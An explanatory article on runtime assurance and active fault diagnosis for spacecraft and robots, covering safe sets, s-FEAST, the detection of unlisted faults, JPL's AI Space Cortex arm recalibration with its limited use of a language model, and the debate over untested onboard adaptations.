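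The safe set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the spacecraft safe indefinitely. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) distinguishes it from the allowable set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. A spacecraft one metre from a space station and closing at 3 metres per second is still in the allowable set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because its thrusters can't stop it in time.

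Engineers often can't calculate the whole safe set for a complicated system, so they use a smaller part of it that is easier to describe. For a spacecraft inspecting a target spacecraft, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses ellipses around the target that can be followed with the engine off. On an ellipse that stays far enough from the target, the inspecting spacecraft needs no thrust to avoid a collision.

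A spacecraft that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there, whatever the main controller commands. This guarantee holds only if the model predicts the motion correctly, the sensors measure the state correctly, the monitor acts in time, and the backup gets the thrust that the calculation assumes. A fault can make any of these assumptions false even when the main controller is working perfectly.

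### A weakened thruster and an outdated model

Suppose a spacecraft approaches a station at speed *v*, and its thrusters can slow it at a rate *a*. To stop in time, it needs a distance of at least

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

At 3 metres per second, with braking of 0.05 metres per second squared, the spacecraft needs 90 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the main controller continue until the station is 90 metres away, then hands over to the backup, which brakes as hard as it can.

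Suppose the thrusters have lost half their strength and nobody has updated the model. The spacecraft needs 180 metres to stop, but the monitor still hands over to the backup at 90 metres. The backup sends the correct commands, and the spacecraft hits the station at 2.1 metres per second. The monitor would have classed the approach as safe until the braking began.

Engineers could assume half-strength thrusters from the start. The monitor would then hand over at 180 metres, early enough to cope with any loss of up to half. But it would interrupt a healthy spacecraft's approach twice as far out, and it still wouldn't prevent a collision if the thrusters had lost 60% of their strength.

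### Safe driving that still fails the mission

A monitor can also miss a threat because its definition of safety is too narrow. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. They put faults into the high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times.

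| Method | Missions completed | Rate of detecting threats to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex filter that checks driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex filter checked for collisions and had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The current-state monitor detected many of the threats, but often only after the mission had become hard to save, so the car completed no more missions with it than with no monitor.

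The gain from 44% to 73% is much larger than the stated uncertainty of 8 or 9 percentage points, but the runs shared three random seeds and three road layouts, so they varied less than 108 independent tests would. In a smaller trial where a neural network chose the commands, the same monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

On runs without faults, the predictive monitor also wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. These error rates are rough, because the success rates in that test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that Tsai and Hariri made only about six runs per setting.

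Most of the remaining failures came from the backup. It had taken over in all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed. It could only slow down and keep to its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic.

For a spacecraft, the test supports checking propellant and deadlines as well as collisions, because a manoeuvre that avoids a collision can still use up the propellant needed to get home. The 73% figure doesn't transfer to spacecraft. The faults were in the commands and the simulated car was undamaged, so the test doesn't show what happens when the monitor's model is out of date.

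### Re-estimating a parameter

The spacecraft with weak thrusters could have measured their strength before it depended on them. Suppose it brakes for 10 seconds while the station is still 300 metres away. Healthy thrusters would slow it by 0.5 metres per second, but it slows by only 0.25, so they must be at about half strength. If the measured change could be wrong by 0.02 metres per second, their true strength is between 46% and 54%, and the monitor should assume 46%. At that strength, the spacecraft needs about 164 metres to stop, and it has about 271 metres left.

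An adaptive controller keeps making estimates like this and adjusts its control law to match. It could make up for half-strength thrusters by doubling the length of short burns. But it can't brake harder than the weakened thrusters allow, so the monitor also has to recalculate the safe set. *The RATTLE Motion Planning Algorithm for Robust Online Parametric Model Improvement* (2022) notes that few studies of this kind have presented results for robots in weightlessness.

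Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, tested a similar correction on a robotic arm at JPL built to imitate a lander collecting samples on an icy moon. They offset one of the arm's seven joints by 30 degrees without changing its sensor reading. Diagnosis software detected that the readings no longer fitted its model of the arm, and the system stopped.

The arm then moved through 38 positions while a camera tracked markers on its scoop. After each move, the software compared the scoop's actual position with the one calculated from the joint readings, then chose the next position to learn as much as possible about the discrepancy. It estimated the offset at 32.7 degrees, which was off by 2.7 degrees but close enough for the arm to collect and deliver its sample. In about ten trials, the accuracy was between 90% and 98%.

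The recalibration took 31 minutes. A round-trip signal between Earth and Europa would take over an hour, and a lander without a relay satellite could communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85. Fixing the arm without waiting for Earth could save a large part of a battery-powered lander's mission.

But the recovery wasn't fully autonomous. The misalignment wasn't visible in the arm's resting position, so a person sent another movement command to reveal it. The researchers had also injected the kind of fault that the recalibration could correct.

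### Manoeuvres that reveal the fault

The result of a test burn can be ambiguous. If the spacecraft seems to slow by only half the expected amount, the thrusters may be weak or the speed sensor may be wrong. If the braking thrusters have failed, a spacecraft that doesn't fire them until it needs to brake may detect the failure too late.

*Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* (Ragan, Riviere and colleagues, 2024) presents s-FEAST, software developed at Caltech that chooses manoeuvres to reveal the fault while avoiding obstacles. The software starts with a list of possible faults and gives each one a probability. It also keeps a separate estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed for each fault, because a sensor reading means something different if the sensor is faulty.

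The software then simulates possible futures. It picks a fault and a position at random according to their probabilities, tries a thruster command, simulates the resulting sensor reading and updates the probabilities. It repeats this for sequences of commands to build a branching tree, and spends most of its time on the branches that have scored well. When its time runs out, it carries out the best first command, takes a real reading and starts again.

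A sequence scores more if it makes the diagnosis more certain, but safety has priority. Any step with too high a risk of collision scores zero, and every other step scores at least *K*/(*K* + 1), where *K* is the number of steps in the sequence (Ragan, 2025, *Planning for an Uncertain Future*). With four steps, each safe step scores between 0.8 and 1. A sequence of four safe steps therefore scores at least 3.2, while a sequence with one unsafe step scores at most 3, however much it would improve the diagnosis.

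In the tests, each step had to have at least a 90% chance of being safe. To check this, the software draws 100 possible positions and works out the margin to the nearest obstacle or boundary for each. With enough samples, it accepts the step if

σ² / μ² ≤ 0.1

where μ is the average margin and σ its standard deviation. The average must therefore be at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero. This rule, based on Chebyshev's inequality, holds whatever the distribution of the margins. If they followed a normal distribution, 1.3 standard deviations would be enough, so s-FEAST rejects some manoeuvres that are safe. But the 90% applies to each step, and the risk can add up if the spacecraft stays near an obstacle for long.

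### Tests of s-FEAST on a collision course

The team tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats on a cushion of air above a very flat floor, so it drifts almost like a spacecraft. Both of its braking thrusters had failed, and it was heading for a model comet. To slow down, it had to turn round and use its other thrusters. The software had 0.78 seconds to choose each command, enough to simulate about 85 futures. It identified the failure and kept the robot from hitting the comet. With an earlier version of the software that did not account for safety, the robot crashed into the comet.

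Ragan also simulated similar situations 1,000 times each, with the spacecraft starting 10 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. A run counted as safe if the spacecraft neither hit the obstacle nor went out of bounds.

| Method | Safe runs, braking thrusters dead | Safe runs, braking thrusters 80% weaker and others stuck slightly on |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures per command | 77.8% | 84.9% |
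| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures per command | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Safety filter looking one step ahead | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Planner looking several steps ahead | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Random commands | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The safety filter and the ordinary planner treated the most likely fault as the true one. When that diagnosis was wrong, they overestimated how well the spacecraft could brake, as the monitor did in the station example. They also made no test manoeuvres, and they correctly diagnosed only about 20% of the faults even when the spacecraft started at rest.

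These results are good evidence that active diagnosis helps, but they are also a reason for caution about the robot's success. The robot simulated about 85 futures per command, and the simulated spacecraft failed in 30% to 38% of runs with 80 futures per command. A faster computer would help because it could simulate more futures, which improved the results.

A more basic limit is that s-FEAST needs a list of possible faults in advance. The simulations used a list of 40, and Ragan acknowledges that this requirement restricts what s-FEAST can do about faults nobody considered. The team also had to calibrate its model for leftover friction before the robot performed reliably.

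### When no listed fault fits

Later work tries to recognise faults that aren't on the list. In *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) describe software that compares the readings with the predictions for each listed fault and rejects any fault whose prediction errors are statistically implausible. If it rejects every fault, it resets the probabilities to equal values and keeps looking, in case noise caused the rejections. If no fault reaches 95% probability by the end, it reports no match.

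Their software also chooses commands whose predicted effects differ as much as possible from one listed fault to another. It multiplies the differences between every pair of faults instead of adding them, because a sum could be large even if two faults had identical predicted effects.

In a simulated system of two water tanks, 20% of the true faults were missing from the software's list of faults. Without the rejection step or the reset, the overall failure rate approached 20%, because the software kept matching unlisted faults to listed ones. With the rejection step, the reset and active commands, the rate fell almost to zero as the software used more readings. On a simulated Mars satellite with weakened control about one axis, the failure rate stayed above 45% with ordinary commands and fell quickly with active ones.

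The method works only if an unlisted fault behaves differently from every listed one. It would still misdiagnose a frozen pipe that produced the same symptoms as a stuck valve. A "no match" result can also mean the evidence was too weak, and it doesn't show what the spacecraft should do next. But it is a good reason to escalate, which a confident wrong diagnosis would not be.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) applies active diagnosis to cameras as well. It simulates a spacecraft near an asteroid and tries to distinguish a damaged camera from poor visibility or movement in the scene.

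### What language models have controlled

AI Space Cortex, the system on JPL's robotic arm, also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model checked battery levels, fault reports and other conditions before a sampling run, and ranked possible sampling sites in camera images. It could approve a run and recommend a site, but a conventional controller turned these decisions into arm movements.

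Separate diagnosis and calibration programs, not the language model, found the arm's fault and calculated the correction. The conventional controller would retry after a minor fault, pause after a more serious one, and enter safe mode and request help if it couldn't repair the damage.

Touma and colleagues added several checks on the language model's choices. Ordinary software removed sites that were out of reach or the wrong size, operators could override the ranking, and the arm pushed a probe into the promising sites before scooping. In the main sampling test, the model gave one site 8 out of 10 and two others medium scores. The probe sank 67 millimetres at one site and less than 2 millimetres everywhere else. If the model had ranked the sites differently and there had been no probe, the arm might have tried to scoop material that was too hard.

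That run took 8 minutes and 40 seconds and ended with a sample in the container. The team reports that the model chose sites consistently in repeated tests but gives no success or failure rate, so we can't tell from these tests how often it would make a bad choice. The tests also provide little evidence about current models, which surpassed GPT-4o long ago. This model ran on OpenAI's servers, but a lander would need one it could run onboard.

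Perseverance's AI-planned drives also relied on outside checks through simulation, and the prototype assistant for a Mars crew relied on crew approval. None of these tests shows whether a language model could safely invent and carry out a repair by itself.

### The dispute over untested adaptations

Supporters of adaptation argue that engineers can't prepare for everything. Fred Hadaegh, a supervisor of the s-FEAST project, says in Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that redundant systems make a spacecraft bigger, heavier and more expensive, so it should be able to work out what has failed and adapt. Ragan adds that engineers will know less in advance when missions go to more distant and unfamiliar places.

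Critics object that an adaptation invented in flight gets its first test on a spacecraft that is already in trouble, whereas engineers can rehearse a prepared response many times on the ground. The software also designs the adaptation with a model that the fault has just put in doubt. Deep Space 1's managers were similarly cautious when they rejected the Remote Agent team's overnight correction.

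This caution is hard to overcome by argument alone. Ragan lists the lack of a flight record among the reasons autonomy has spread slowly in space, but software can't build a record if nobody will fly it. Prepared responses can also be untested in practice, as the panel pointing in Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode was.

One reply to critics is to limit what the software may do. It might be free to change heaters or data rates but need permission to fire an engine. Alternatively, a runtime assurance filter could block its dangerous commands. Caltech describes s-FEAST as an emergency response that hands control back after dealing with the danger. But strict limits can rule out the action the spacecraft needs, and a filter with an outdated model may let a dangerous command through.

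The software can also favor steps that the spacecraft can undo. If the arm's new calibration had been wrong, the software could have restored the old one. A burn is harder to reverse, because the propellant is gone and reversing it takes another burn with thrusters that may also be faulty. The spacecraft can start with a short pulse and compare the result with its prediction before trying a longer one, but it can't try a parachute release on a small scale first.

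Supporters also propose simulating an adaptation before using it, as s-FEAST does. Simulation can reveal a bad plan but not a mistake in its own model. The software can reduce this risk by testing plans under several possible faults, including thrusters weaker than its best estimate, and choosing one that is safe in all of them. But it can't simulate a fault it has no way to represent.

All three safeguards take time, so they fit best where the wait-or-act rule favours acting but the danger is still minutes away. Ragan writes that if a spacecraft has only seconds to respond, s-FEAST can't gather more evidence, and switching to a complete backup system may be better. In the station example, a test burn at 300 metres left room to stop, but by 90 metres braking could no longer prevent the collision. For the same reason, Caltech suggests running s-FEAST before a risky manoeuvre, when nothing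 seems wrong yet.
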